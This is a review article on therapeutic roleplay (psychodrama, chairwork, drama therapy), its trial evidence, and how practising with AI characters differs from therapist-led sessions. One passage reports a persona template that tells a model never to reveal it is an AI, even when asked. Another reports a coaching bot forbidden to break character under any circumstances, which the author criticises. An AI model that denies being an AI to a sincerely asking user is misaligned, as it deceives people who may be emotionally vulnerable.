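# When Roleplay with AI Characters Helps or Harms: Evidence from Drama Therapy, Psychodrama and Grief Treatment

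## How therapeutic roleplay works, and how AI character play differs

Therapeutic roleplay is the use of acting in psychological treatment. For example, a patient who has quarrelled with his brother acts out the quarrel, speaking to his brother or as him. Therapists have worked this way for about a century, mainly in psychodrama, chairwork and drama therapy. In the 2020s millions of people began to do something similar at home, with AI systems that speak as characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) reports over 20 million active users and 18 million characters on one such service, Character.AI. Most of the popular characters offer romance, but some users say they go to them for comfort or to practise for situations that have gone badly before.

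### Psychodrama, chairwork and drama therapy

Jacob Levy Moreno, a Romanian-born psychiatrist working in Vienna, dated psychodrama from 1921, when he appeared on a theatre stage dressed as a court jester, beside an empty throne, and invited audience members to come up and play a leader. In *Pull up a chair*, a history of the method, the clinical psychologist Pugh (2017) writes that by most accounts the evening was a failure. Moreno kept the idea and built a group therapy on it, in which patients act out scenes from their own lives as if they were happening now. Psychoanalysts at the time had their patients talk instead, and *Surveying 80 Years of Psychodrama Research* notes that traditional therapists thought acting out a neurosis would harm the patient. In *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal (2019) write that the therapy is distinctive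 because patients speak in the first person and address the important people in their lives rather than talking about them.

Fritz Perls, the founder of gestalt therapy, took the empty chair into one-to-one treatment. He disagreed with Moreno about who should play the other people in a patient's life, a question that bears directly on AI characters. Moreno let other group members play the patient's father or wife. Perls thought other people would distort the part, so his patients played everyone themselves, changing seats as they changed roles. Therapists now call this family of exercises chairwork. In the empty-chair form, the patient talks to an imagined person. In the two-chair form, the patient moves between two sides of themselves, such as an inner critic and the side it criticizes. The therapist and patient may also act out a difficult meeting together.

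Drama therapy relies more on invention than psychodrama does. The North American Drama Therapy Association defines it as the intentional use of drama and theatre processes to reach therapeutic goals, and Armstrong, Frydman and Rowe's *A snapshot of empirical drama therapy research* includes studies of masks, puppets, face-painting and story-making. In North America, drama therapists hold a master's degree or a doctorate. A psychodrama patient plays himself at the family table, while a drama therapy patient might play a stranger unjustly accused of a crime and approach the same hurt indirectly. Robert Landy, a drama therapy theorist, attributed the benefit to aesthetic distance, the state in which a player feels the role's emotion and still knows it is a role. The two therapies now overlap more, since some psychodramatists also use metaphor and fantasy.

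### One psychodrama session

Psychodrama schools long disagreed about what their techniques were. *The Core Techniques of Morenian Psychodrama* (Cruz, Sales and colleagues, 2018) collects 56 techniques from 20 texts and presents a core of 11, agreed on with 22 psychodramatists from 11 countries. A session needs a stage, a protagonist (the patient whose scene it is), a director (the therapist), helpers called auxiliary egos, and an audience (the rest of the group). The session has three phases: warm-up, action and sharing.

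In an invented case that combines these elements, Tom is 34, has not spoken to his father for six years, and wants to visit him. The group warms up with games that help people relax and bring up personal material, and by the end of the warm-up Tom has become the protagonist.

The action starts when the director asks Tom to arrange furniture like his father's kitchen and pick someone to play his father. The helper has never met Tom's father, so the director calls for **role reversal**. Tom sits in his father's chair and answers as his father would, with the same pauses and folded arms, while the helper watches to learn the part. Role reversal also makes Tom look at himself through his father's eyes. It was the most common technique in the review by Cruz and colleagues, appearing in 15 of the 20 texts.

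They swap back, and Tom says he has only come about the house. Another group member stands behind him, copies his posture and says, "I wanted you to ask how I was." This is **doubling**, in which a helper voices what the player leaves unsaid. It also lets the director test a guess about Tom's feelings, because Tom can accept or reject the line. In **mirroring**, Tom leaves the stage and watches someone else play him, looking at the floor and speaking flatly. Cruz and colleagues advise using a professional helper for mirroring, since the patient can easily feel mocked.

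If Tom freezes, the director can also ask him to think aloud. She can tell the helper to play the father against type, so that an authoritarian man becomes humble, to see how Tom responds. She can have Tom practise his opening sentence until he can say it. Then the players leave their parts (de-roling), and in the sharing phase the group members say what the scene brought up from their own lives.

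### How a language model comes to speak as a character

A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how this produces a character. The text begins with instructions, usually hidden from the user, that describe a part. The user's messages and the model's replies are added below, and each new reply continues the whole text. If the instructions describe a gruff retired bus driver, the likeliest continuation is something such a person would say. The instructions can be as short as a name and a greeting, which are all that Character.AI requires from a creator. They can also be strict. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) instructs the model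 to stay in character and not to reveal that it is an AI, even if the user asks.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a model playing a character to an improviser more than to an actor who has studied a script. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object has not settled on one, unless the system keeps private notes. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the player asks it to redo the final reveal, it may name a different object. So if Tom asks an AI father why he stopped calling, the model makes up a reason on the spot, and it may give a different one if Tom has it redo the reply.

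*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the polite assistant that most people meet in a chatbot as already a character, even before a user gives it a part to play. On this account, models learn to simulate many kinds of people from their training text, and developers then train them further towards one helpful persona. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often pulled the three models they studied away from that persona.

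### Who plays whom

People give AI characters several kinds of roles. *Customizing Emotional Support*, a field study by Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), documented a good range of them. Over seven to ten days, 22 lonely adults in China built their own chatbots and created 118 personas in total.

Users often play themselves while the AI plays someone else. One man told an AI version of his ex-partner the regrets he had never voiced. A doctoral student used an AI supervisor to work out what her real one expected. This resembles empty-chair work, except that the AI, rather than the patient, supplies the reply.

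Sometimes the user and the AI both play characters. A young woman whose family had favoured sons over daughters played a spoiled son, with the AI as his doting mother, to find out what that love felt like. The user can also be the only one playing a role. *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (Kang, 2026) draws on earlier work with actors who kept journals in character while an AI supplied the questions. Users can also reverse roles, as Tom could by playing his father and having the AI play Tom.

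The AI can also direct the scene from outside it. Kieserman and colleagues found that many Character.AI users want a co-author who moves the plot along more than a partner who plays one part. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) describes a training system in which one model plays a role while another follows the conversation as a coach and decides whether to step in.

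### Tom rehearses at home

Suppose Tom has no group and opens a chatbot instead. He describes his father and asks the AI to play him. People already prepare for hard conversations in much this way. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) told the AI how the other person usually behaved, so that it could help plan wording and boundaries. Tom can start at midnight, try his first sentence twenty times, and be clumsy with nobody watching. But he now has to do most of the work that the director and the group did.

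| Job | In the session | With an AI character alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether Tom is ready, and for which scene | Director | Tom |
| Play the father | A helper whom Tom has coached | The model, from Tom's description |
| Voice what Tom leaves unsaid | A double | No one, unless Tom steps out of the scene and asks |
| Show Tom how he comes across | A helper, as his mirror | Tom can reread the transcript, without voice or posture |
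| Slow or stop the scene | Director | Tom, if he thinks of it |
| End the roles and talk afterwards | Director and group | No one |

The largest difference, in the second row, is where the father's lines come from. In psychodrama they come from a person whom Tom has taught and can correct, and in chairwork they come from Tom himself. Pugh describes a patient, Susan, who told her absent mother how much her leaving had hurt, then moved to the mother's chair and spoke the apology she had waited years for, knowing the words were her own. An AI father's apology comes from the model, and it may come too easily. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues found their harsher characters "too neutral and calm", and a student who wanted to confront an irritable adviser could not get the AI to lose its temper.

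That study used older models, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway, had six models play the characters from there, and compared each character's action at 3,846 decisions with what the same model did without the persona. The characters kept their knowledge, traits and relationships, but the stories were less heated than the human-written originals and left the central conflicts unresolved. When a character's action differed from what the model did without the persona, the model's action was the more cautious. The study tested stories, not therapy, but it suggests that an AI father could know the right things and sound right, yet not push as hard as the real one.

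Playing the father gently is sometimes reasonable, and the director in the session could ask for it on purpose. The young woman who played the favoured son got an AI mother who was fair to her daughters too. This spoiled the experiment, but she said it gave her a different kind of comfort. The danger is in expecting the real person to be as gentle. A director who softens the father knows she has done so and can discuss it with Tom. If Tom practises with an AI at home, he may expect his real father to respond the same way.

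Software could do some of the missing jobs. In psychodrama, one person plays the father and another directs, so the first can stay in character while the second stops the scene. The managers' training system copies this separation by using a second model. This is harder when a single character has to do both jobs. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), a voice system for practising difficult workplace talks, the instructions for the simulated employee forbid breaking character "under any circumstances". That consistency is useful for rehearsing an annual review, but when Tom is in tears at one in the morning, the same rule would prevent the interruption that a therapist is there to make.

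### How far typed play is embodied

Embodied roleplay means acting a part in the first person instead of describing it from outside, and typed speech can count. Tom is in the scene if he types "You never once rang me" to his father, but he is talking about it if he types "I'm angry that my father never rang".

Typed roleplay still loses most of what the body adds. *Re-enacting the Bodily Self on Stage* argues that role reversal lets protagonists notice where their words and their bodies disagree, but Tom's flat voice can't be heard in a text chat. Kang similarly argues that drama therapy works through voice, body, space and expression, little of which can be observed with a text-only partner. Movement may also matter in itself. Pugh cites research in which chairwork helped less when patients stayed in one seat, though nobody has established why.

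Voice systems restore some of the physical presence that typed roleplay lacks. This loss is not unique to AI, since therapists have also run psychodrama by video call, as in *Videoconferencing analytic psychodrama in treating young adults' psychological suffering*. Some people may prefer less presence. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues chose matching voices and avatars for their comforting characters but not for the people who upset them, and the researchers suspect that some were avoiding a confrontation they could see and hear. In typed play, people take on a role in their wording but hardly at all with their bodies, so findings about therapies that use physical movement apply to it least where the movement itself produces the benefit.

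### How to read the trials

Many people seek treatment at their worst and would improve somewhat anyway. A study that measures patients only before and after therapy cannot distinguish that recovery from the therapy's effect. One study in the review by Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal gave 25 Nigerian children with social anxiety three days of psychodrama and had no comparison group, so part of any change might have happened without the psychodrama.

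A control group deals with this by including similar people who are put on a waiting list, get their usual care, or do another activity that takes as much time and attention. The choice matters because almost any therapy looks better compared with a waiting list than with another treatment. In a randomised trial, chance decides who goes into which group, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck. Patients in a drama trial know whether they have been acting, and if they expect it to help, that can bias their answers to questionnaires. Drug trials can avoid this problem by using a dummy pill.

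Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert the result to **Cohen's d**, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

If the treated group ends with an average depression score of 14, the control group ends with 18, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 8, then d is (18 − 14) ÷ 8 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient is doing better than about 58% of the control group at a d of 0.2, 69% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.8. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples and can be interpreted the same way.

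Small trials give imprecise estimates. With 15 people in each group, a measured effect size of d = 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.2, which includes both a slight harm and a very large benefit. Pooling many trials in a meta-analysis narrows the range but does not remove biases the trials share.

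## What trials of drama therapy and psychodrama found

On average, people who take part in drama therapy or psychodrama end up with moderately better mental health than people in comparison groups. *Effectiveness of Drama-Based Therapies on Mental Health Outcomes* (Orkibi, Keisari and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest estimate, pooling 30 controlled studies with 1,567 participants. Most studies measured several outcomes, which gave 144 effect sizes with an average of d = 0.50 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64). The researchers found no significant difference between psychodrama and drama therapy, and no other feature of the clients, treatments or studies that they tested clearly changed the result.

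If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 69% of treated people finish above the control group's average. A randomly chosen treated person will do better than a randomly chosen control about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. The benefit is worth having, but many people in the control groups still did better than many who had weeks of treatment. Orkibi and colleagues describe the effect as similar to that of other psychotherapies.

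Their pool contained no studies from China, so a separate Chinese analysis is a useful check. In *Effectiveness of psychodrama on mental health outcomes based on Chinese samples*, Wang, Ding and Luo (2024) combined seven studies with 332 people and found a larger effect, 0.77, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.95. This check is limited, partly because only five of the seven studies were randomised. In four, everyone took antidepressants, so the comparison shows what psychodrama added to the drugs. Three of those four treated depressed adults with childhood trauma and share several authors, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated trials would be.

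Oliver, Grummitt and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma*, re-examined one of the three trials and found that patients improved in both the psychodrama group and the health education group. At the end, the groups differed significantly only in how they coped with problems, not in depression or anxiety.

Some older results are too good to believe. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of nine Chinese studies that found an effect size of 2.04 for depression, which would mean the average psychodrama patient did better than 98% of the controls. Careful trials of any talking treatment for depression find far smaller effects, and a result this large usually means there is a problem in the studies.

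### Small studies and missing results

López-González, Morales-Landazábal and Topa (2021), in *Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues*, found 15 controlled trials of group psychodrama, seven of them from Turkey. The trials included 642 people in total, an average of about 43 per trial, or 21 per group. If psychodrama has an effect size of 0.50, a trial of that size has only about a one in three chance of detecting it on any single measure. A trial would need roughly 64 people per group to have an 80% chance.

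Small trials also make publication bias worse. With 21 people per group, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is about 0.62 or more. If researchers mostly publish significant results, most published trials of that size will show effects above 0.62 even where the true effect is 0.3, and pooling them will not correct the error.

There are hints that some disappointing studies were never published. Maya Segura, Perez-Berbel and colleagues (2025), in *Psychodrama*, reviewed 27 studies published between 2018 and 2022, and 22% of them reported no significant change on any measure. That is a low share for studies this small, even if the therapy works. Part of the explanation is that a study with five questionnaires has five chances of a significant result. Also, 40% of the studies had no comparison group, so any natural recovery counted in the therapy's favour. But unpublished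 studies are likely part of the explanation too. Wang and colleagues found signs of missing studies for measures of well-being, though not for symptoms, but their seven studies are too few to settle the matter.

Few of the studies in the same review by Maya Segura and colleagues had a strong design. Only 11% were randomised, and about a quarter followed people up after treatment ended. None used a manual (a written protocol that would let another therapist deliver the same treatment), so two studies of "psychodrama" may have tested rather different treatments.

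### Who judged the improvement

In the 11 randomised psychodrama comparisons that Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal reviewed, the main outcomes were all self-reported by people who knew which treatment they had received. That knowledge can bias ratings, and using outside raters avoids this only if they don't know who had the therapy. *A systematic review of dramatherapy interventions used to alleviate emotional distress* (Keiller, Tjasink and colleagues, 2023) covered 15 papers on young people aged 8 to 18. Three of the studies had a control group, and none kept the raters blind.

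A British school trial in their review compared drama therapy with adult-led curriculum lessons in 122 children at risk of emotional or behavioural problems. Teachers reported a medium improvement in anxiety, low mood and similar problems after drama therapy (d = 0.52, measured from before to after) and almost none after the lessons (0.03). Parents of the drama group reported less improvement (0.37), and the children reported less still (0.25). The teachers knew which children had received drama therapy, so they may have seen what they hoped to see, or they may have noticed a real improvement that did not show at home. The gap between their ratings and those of the parents and children was still there a year later.

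In another trial, with 123 adolescent immigrants and refugees in Canada, the programme's apparent benefit depended on the questionnaire. It had almost no effect on the main scale, with effect sizes of 0.17 in teachers' ratings and 0.03 in the young people's own. The young people did report that their difficulties interfered less with daily life, a medium-to-large effect of 0.77, but their teachers saw no such change.

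The largest effects in this literature come from studies without a control group. In one, 11 teenagers had drama therapy at a two-week summer camp after a school shooting in the United States, and their anxiety fell by d = 2.18. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.50 from controlled studies, and Keiller and colleagues warn that their calculation method may inflate it.

The evidence is weakest for trauma. Oliver and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 1,234 trauma-exposed people and rated the certainty of the evidence very low, the lowest grade on a standard scale. Post-traumatic stress symptoms fell in all three studies that compared drama with something else, but in one the comparison group was self-selected and the researchers ran no statistical test. Drama showed no clear advantage in four of five comparisons for anxiety, or in either of the two for depression.

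This suggests that the true average benefit is positive but smaller than 0.50. Correcting for a moderate number of unpublished trials that found no benefit, and for some raters who hoped to see improvement, would lower the pooled result to 0.3, but lowering it to zero would require many such trials.

### Acting, or two hours with a group and a therapist

People in psychodrama spend about two hours a week in a group that listens to them, led by a professional who expects them to get better. Any of this could help them even if they never acted out a scene. *From Therapeutic Factors to Mechanisms of Change in the Creative Arts Therapies* (de Witte, Orkibi and colleagues, 2021) lists a safe setting, a good relationship with the therapist and mutual support in the group among the factors drama therapies share with other therapies. A few trials have come close to isolating the effect of the acting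 by giving the comparison group something else to do.

| Participants | Comparison group | Result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Turkish university students with high hopelessness | A reading group, or no treatment | Psychodrama did better on hopelessness and well-being; ten weeks later only the gain in hopelessness remained | Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal |
| 36 Turkish high-school students with aggression problems | Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), or no treatment | Both therapies reduced aggression, CBT by more | Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal |
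| 21 Turkish master's students with relationship difficulties | A shorter course on study methods | No difference in insecure attachment | Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal |
| 81 Latino adolescents in the United States | A support group | No difference at the end; psychodrama ahead a year later | Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal |
| 15 British women who had experienced domestic abuse | One-to-one sessions with a key worker | Both groups improved, the drama therapy group by more | Oliver and colleagues |

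In the American trial, the advantage of acting appeared only later, as one might expect if the adolescents had learned something they went on using. If acting had mainly given them a pleasant evening, its advantage should have been largest straight afterwards and then faded. But this is only one trial, and the Turkish comparison is some evidence against a particular benefit from acting, since CBT (a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour) involved much less acting and did better.

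A newer trial, *Psychodrama for Mental Health Promotion in Nursing Students* (2026), is better designed for the question. One group had 12 weekly psychodrama sessions while the other prepared group presentations on the same themes, so the main planned difference between them was the use of psychodrama techniques.

Even if trials clearly showed that psychodrama works, they would not show which of its techniques helped. An older analysis of 25 experiments, summarised by Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal, found the best results for role reversal and doubling. Those experiments date from 1965 to 1999, and Wang and colleagues point out that some measured things like decision-making instead of mental health. Later studies have made the question harder to answer because researchers often say so little about what happened in sessions. Berghs, Prick and colleagues (2022), in *Drama Therapy for Children and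 Adolescents with Psychosocial Problems*, found benefits for young people but poor descriptions of what therapists did and why it should work. Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal could not tell what the treatment consisted of in three of the 11 randomised psychodrama comparisons, and only six reports stated that a psychodramatist had led it.

### What clients say helped or got in the way

Clients can describe things that a depression score doesn't measure. *Client experiences of drama therapy* (2025) reviews 20 studies that used interviews or similar methods, with 302 clients in total. It sorts their accounts into what supported them, what was difficult but still supportive, and what obstructed the therapy. Clients valued the chance to work on personal problems and said it strengthened their relationships with other people. Many especially valued the playful and symbolic parts, but others found these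 difficult or said they obstructed the therapy.

The element that most distinguishes drama therapy from talking divides the people who try it. A mask may help a shy man say something he never could as himself, while another man in the group may spend the hour distracted by how odd it seems for an adult to wear one.

For *The benefits and hazards of psychodrama in the management of mental illness*, Ahmed and Tyrer (2025) interviewed five men who had rehearsed or performed plays as part of their treatment for conditions including depression, social anxiety and alcohol dependence. All five described benefits, including a sense of purpose and of belonging to a cast. Three also described harm or discomfort. One felt childish and was glad his family wasn't watching. Another became so self-conscious that he gave up. A disappointing audience could demoralise a performer, which was a particular problem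 for the man with social anxiety. Acting also gave the men a way to release anger, but one said it could lead him to overstate things and "say or do things which I wouldn't do normally".

A sample of five men is too small to show how common any of this is. Tyrer had written the plays and already knew all the patients, which if anything would have made them more reluctant to complain. Most researchers ask even less about adverse effects. Ahmed and Tyrer write that much of the published work consists of uncontrolled studies by enthusiasts for the treatment, who tend to play down or omit such effects.

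### Harm that few studies measured

Maya Segura and colleagues report finding no harm caused by the treatment itself in the 27 studies they reviewed. This is reassuring only to the extent that the original researchers looked for harm. In the trauma review, Oliver and colleagues list the outcomes assessed in each of their 26 studies, and none is a count of adverse events. The closest is from a study in which researchers asked four women in addiction treatment what had hindered them. Nobody knows how often most of these therapies make people worse.

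Some people get worse in any psychotherapy. *No pain, no gain revisited* cites estimates that 5 to 10% of adults in psychotherapy trials finish worse off than they began, as do 7 to 15% of those with substance use disorders. These estimates don't measure harm caused by therapy, because some people would have declined without treatment and others lose a job or a partner partway through. But a small drama trial could miss deterioration at these rates. If none of 21 treated people got worse, the true rate could still be as high as 13%.

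An average improvement can hide people who got worse. One British clinic gave four teenage girls a mix of drama therapy and mindfulness, and their average improvement was sizable (d = 0.79). But Keiller and colleagues note that one girl improved meaningfully, two hardly changed, and one got very slightly worse. Oliver and colleagues describe a man in treatment for domestic violence who became less aggressive but lonelier over several years of drama therapy combined with another treatment.

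People who leave early can disappear from the results. In one university trauma group that used psychodrama with yoga and mindfulness, eight people started and five finished. If some of the three left because the scenes upset them, a study of only those who finished would make the treatment look safer than it was. Only four of the seven Chinese studies gave details of dropout. Good dropout figures are especially important for drama therapy because they are needed to test one argument for offering it, that it might suit people who drop out of standard trauma treatment.

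Acting out an assault or a disaster carries a risk of **retraumatisation**, in which the person relives the terror without getting any relief from it. To guard against this, several programmes in the trauma review combined the acting with work on feeling safe, and used invented stories or metaphors so that people could approach what had happened without replaying it directly. One programme had young people in residential care practise different responses to threatening situations in planned stages. These precautions are sensible, but the studies did not measure how often retraumatisation happens with or without them.

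There is also no well-tested list of people who should avoid these therapies. Ahmed and Tyrer recommend more careful screening before anyone is offered drama, and warn that an enthusiastic therapist may talk an unsuitable patient into it, but they do not propose criteria. It is hard to decide whom to exclude because a condition that makes acting difficult may also be one that the therapy is meant to treat. Social anxiety was what made acting hardest for one of their patients, and psychodramatists try to treat it.

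Another worry is that people with psychosis, who already struggle to tell what is real, might find it hard to leave a role. *A systematic review of dramatherapy interventions used to support adults with psychosis* (Melvin, Green and colleagues, 2024) screened 8,541 papers and found 11 that met its criteria. The effects it highlights include fewer psychotic symptoms, better relationships, and less anxiety when making choices. These results count against a rule that people with psychosis should never act, but they do not show which patients can act safely, or whether they could do so without a therapist who can stop the scene.

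### What carries over to roleplay without a therapist

None of these figures estimates the effect of acting alone with an AI character. The pooled 0.50 comes from therapy that qualified professionals delivered, mostly to groups. In recent psychodrama studies, therapy typically lasted 8 to 13 weekly sessions. It isn't clear how much of an already uncertain effect would remain without the therapist, the group and the planned last session.

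In a study by Oliver and colleagues, seventeen women who had survived breast cancer took six weekly improvisation classes on things like trust, listening and building a scene, with a theatre practitioner among the leaders. Their anxiety and depression improved and were still better a month later. The study had no comparison group, and the women had a teacher and one another, but it suggests that acting may help people even when nobody presents it as treatment.

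Drama therapy can also help when it is delivered remotely. World Alliance of Dramatherapy (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Elkarif, Orkibi and Keisari in which remote drama therapy reduced isolation and improved well-being among older adults who rarely left home. This gives little indication of what would happen if AI characters replaced the people on the other side of the screen.

Some of these hazards may carry over to roleplay with an AI more than others. Much of what troubled the men in Ahmed and Tyrer's study, such as feeling silly, freezing and waiting for an audience to respond, came from being watched. Tom has no audience at home, but if he finds being watched hardest, he gets no practice at it. Anger can build without an audience. If Tom starts saying things to his AI father that he would never normally say, he can keep going for as long as the AI keeps answering.

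## The distance between a player and a role

Shouting at his AI father could help Tom or leave him worse off. Drama therapists would say this depends partly on whether he reaches aesthetic distance, a point between being so close to the scene that he is simply furious and being so far from it that he can explain his anger fluently without feeling it.

### From Scheff to Landy

The idea goes back to the sociologist Thomas Scheff, who set it out in *The Distancing of Emotion in Ritual* (1977) and in a book two years later. Scheff argued that people carry distress they never fully expressed when it arose, such as grief that a child had to hide. A ritual or a play can bring the distress back in safer circumstances, so someone weeping over Romeo and Juliet may also be weeping over their own losses. He called this release catharsis, and thought it came only when a person was participant and observer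 at once, because someone who only participates relives the distress and someone who only observes has no feeling to release.

Robert Landy brought the idea of distance into drama therapy in a 1983 article, *The Use of Distancing in Drama Therapy*, and developed it in later books, including one from 1996. An **under-distanced** player is so close to the material that they are overwhelmed by emotion and learn nothing. An **over-distanced** player analyses the material without being moved by it. Landy held that change happens between the two, where players recognise themselves through a role.

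Theatre has a similar divide. Stanislavski wanted actors to draw on their own emotions, while Brecht wanted audiences to keep thinking. In *Psychodrama and Drama Therapy*, Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann (1996) report a common view, which they find too simple, that psychodrama follows Stanislavski and drama therapy follows Brecht. They describe a drama therapist who brought *Antigone* to a group whose members agreed not to relate it to their own families, a limit that a psychodramatist would be very unlikely to accept. They argue that any dramatic therapy needs both involvement and distance. Adding fiction can also bring a player closer to the material. Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann point out the paradox that people reveal things in a scene that they would never say directly, because they feel safe when it is only a game.

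Calling aesthetic distance a midpoint is slightly misleading, because a bored player is also neither flooded with feeling nor analysing. *The experience of acting* argues that a player at aesthetic distance is present in the drama in two opposed ways at once. If that is right, the player needs a lot of both feeling and awareness, and a moderate amount of each may not be enough.

### How therapists adjust the distance

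Therapists can change several things about a scene to move a player one way or the other.

| What changes | Closer | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The player's own history | An invented story or a fairy tale |
| Names | Real ones | Fictional ones |
| Tense | "He is walking towards me" | "He walked towards me" |
| Person | "I am scared" | "She is scared" |
| Body | The player's own | A puppet, or another group member |

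Drama Therapy Central's *Key Principles*, by the drama therapist Sally Bailey, recommends more fiction, metaphor or puppetry for clients overwhelmed by a situation, and less fiction for those who have retreated into thought. A puppet can also help when a patient has stopped responding to people. Cruz and colleagues describe a director who speaks through a doll. None of these changes guarantees a result, because the emotions in any role can feel very real, as Bailey notes.

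In two published cases, therapists changed the distance between player and role in opposite directions. The drama therapist Renée Emunah worked with Shawn, a 32-year-old woman whose emotions quickly overwhelmed her. Emunah asked other group members to act out those emotions so that Shawn could watch each one separately, from the outside. Later Shawn played them herself, and said that having feelings did not have to kill her.

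Landy had the opposite problem with Derick, a student whose father had been an abusive alcoholic. In a session released on DVD in 2005, Derick made up a story about a man and his father, then played the father apologising to his son. He seemed to have trouble reaching the emotion. Landy told him to imagine he was an actor delivering the lines with feeling, and this added pretence brought out more of the emotion.

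Many therapists start with roles far from a client's own life and move closer over time. Bailey describes Emunah's five-phase model, in which a group begins with games and invented scenes and acts out personal history only in the fourth phase. Some groups never reach that phase, and children often benefit from fiction alone. People who use AI characters often start with roles close to their own lives. Tom asked for his own father, when he could have asked for a stranger called Frank who had fallen out with his son. Designers of AI systems that represent the dead face a related choice about whether the system speaks as the dead person or about them.

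### Has anyone tested the theory?

Therapists clearly use the idea. *Aesthetic distance* (2025) builds a model of practice from interviews with 20 experienced drama therapists and psychodramatists. The therapists described the concept as having several layers and dimensions. They judged a client's distance by various kinds of expression, and thought their own distance from the scene mattered too. But interviews can't show that the model is true, and a therapist who believes in aesthetic distance will tend to remember the sessions that fit it.

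Direct tests of distance are hard to find. Armstrong and colleagues sorted studies of drama therapy methods into 16 groups, none of them about distance. They cite one study of puppetry, a standard way to add distance, in which people with severe mental illness said it had helped them but their measured symptoms showed no clear change. *From Therapeutic Factors to Mechanisms of Change in the Creative Arts Therapies* lists "working at a safe distance" among the factors specific to drama therapy and psychodrama, but cites only one study for it. Players of tabletop role-playing games report more confidence and social connection, but *Dungeons & Dragons in Schools* acknowledges that the studies do not isolate distance as the cause.

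A proper test would randomly assign people to play the same scene with little, moderate or great distance from the role. Researchers would measure feeling and awareness of the role separately, then compare how well the groups were doing some weeks later. Landy's theory predicts that the middle group would do best. If the most distant group did just as well, therapists could drop the theory's warning against too much distance and keep everyone safely distant from their roles.

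### Experiments on self-distancing

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people cope better when they think about their own situation as an outsider would. In *Self-Talk as a Regulatory Mechanism*, Kross, Bruehlman-Senecal and colleagues (2014) reported seven studies with 585 people. Some participants thought about a stressful event using "I", and others used "you" or their own name. In one study they had to make a good first impression, and in another they gave a speech. In both, the people who avoided "I" felt less distress and performed better according to raters, and they dwelt less on the speech afterwards. The benefit did not depend on how socially anxious people were.

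White, Prager and colleagues (2017) tested something closer to roleplay in *The "Batman Effect"*. They gave 180 children, aged four and six, a dull task to do for ten minutes and let them take breaks to play an attractive video game whenever they wanted. Some children asked themselves, "Am I working hard?" Others asked the question using their own name. The rest pretended to be a hero such as Batman and asked, "Is Batman working hard?" The children playing a hero worked longest, followed by those using their own name and then those using "I".

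These results make it plausible that a small change of name or pronoun can alter how someone feels and behaves. They are much weaker evidence about therapy, because ten minutes of persistence is very different from recovery. Distance may not even explain the hero result, since children know that Batman works hard and may have copied him. A group pretending to be a famously lazy character would have helped to separate the two explanations.

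The two papers also don't match Landy's theory. More distance was better in both, and neither set of experiments was designed to find the point at which it becomes harmful. Someone about to give a speech has good reason to want less feeling, but the same calming technique could help a man who has never been able to cry about his father go on avoiding the subject, when he may need to feel more.

### Arts therapists try ChatGPT

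*Emotional Algorithms* (Rosendorff, 2025), a master's project in drama therapy at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, describes two 90-minute Zoom workshops in which four arts therapists tried ChatGPT. They used it to invent characters and write each one a monologue about a struggle. They also worked in pairs to have it write scenes, and then performed the results. ChatGPT supplied the scripts but did not act opposite anyone.

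Some of the therapists felt closer to their characters than they had expected. One said that her character, Sunny, reminded her of her younger self. Another found it strange that a machine had written her monologue, but liked that she would never have put it that way. Rosendorff noticed that participants could treat the text as ChatGPT's work even though they had supplied the main points. This lets players disown the words while speaking them, a kind of distance that the usual list of techniques leaves out. But one participant said she couldn't fully connect to something no human had created, which sounds like over-distance.

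The wording of the request mattered too. A plain request for a sad monologue produced a shallow one, but when the prompt included a character's trauma history, one therapist called the result "surprisingly moving". One participant's first character was male, and she had to ask explicitly for a female immigrant. A client who didn't think to ask might end up with a character too unlike them to be useful.

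The four participants were all therapists who volunteered, and nobody measured distance or compared ChatGPT's scripts with scripts written by people. Rosendorff suggests that clients could rehearse difficult conversations with AI characters that adapt to them, but nobody tried this in the workshops.

### Kang's interaction gap

Kang proposes having a patient play the same fictional role twice, once with an AI partner and once with a human one. The therapist would look for consistent differences, which Kang calls the interaction gap. The patient might say "maybe" more often with one partner, avoid a topic, pause longer or stand further away. Some patients may be more guarded with the AI and others with the person, and Kang doesn't assume that people show a truer self to a machine. A therapist might learn something from either pattern about the social pressures a patient feels.

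This is a proposal, and no patient data supports it yet. It grew out of interviews with the actors who kept journals in character. One said that discussing a script with people was exhausting because it meant having to win the argument, and that AI removed that need. Kang acknowledges that actors are not patients. The research Kang cites on whether people confide more in machines is also mixed, and some studies find no difference in how deeply people disclose.

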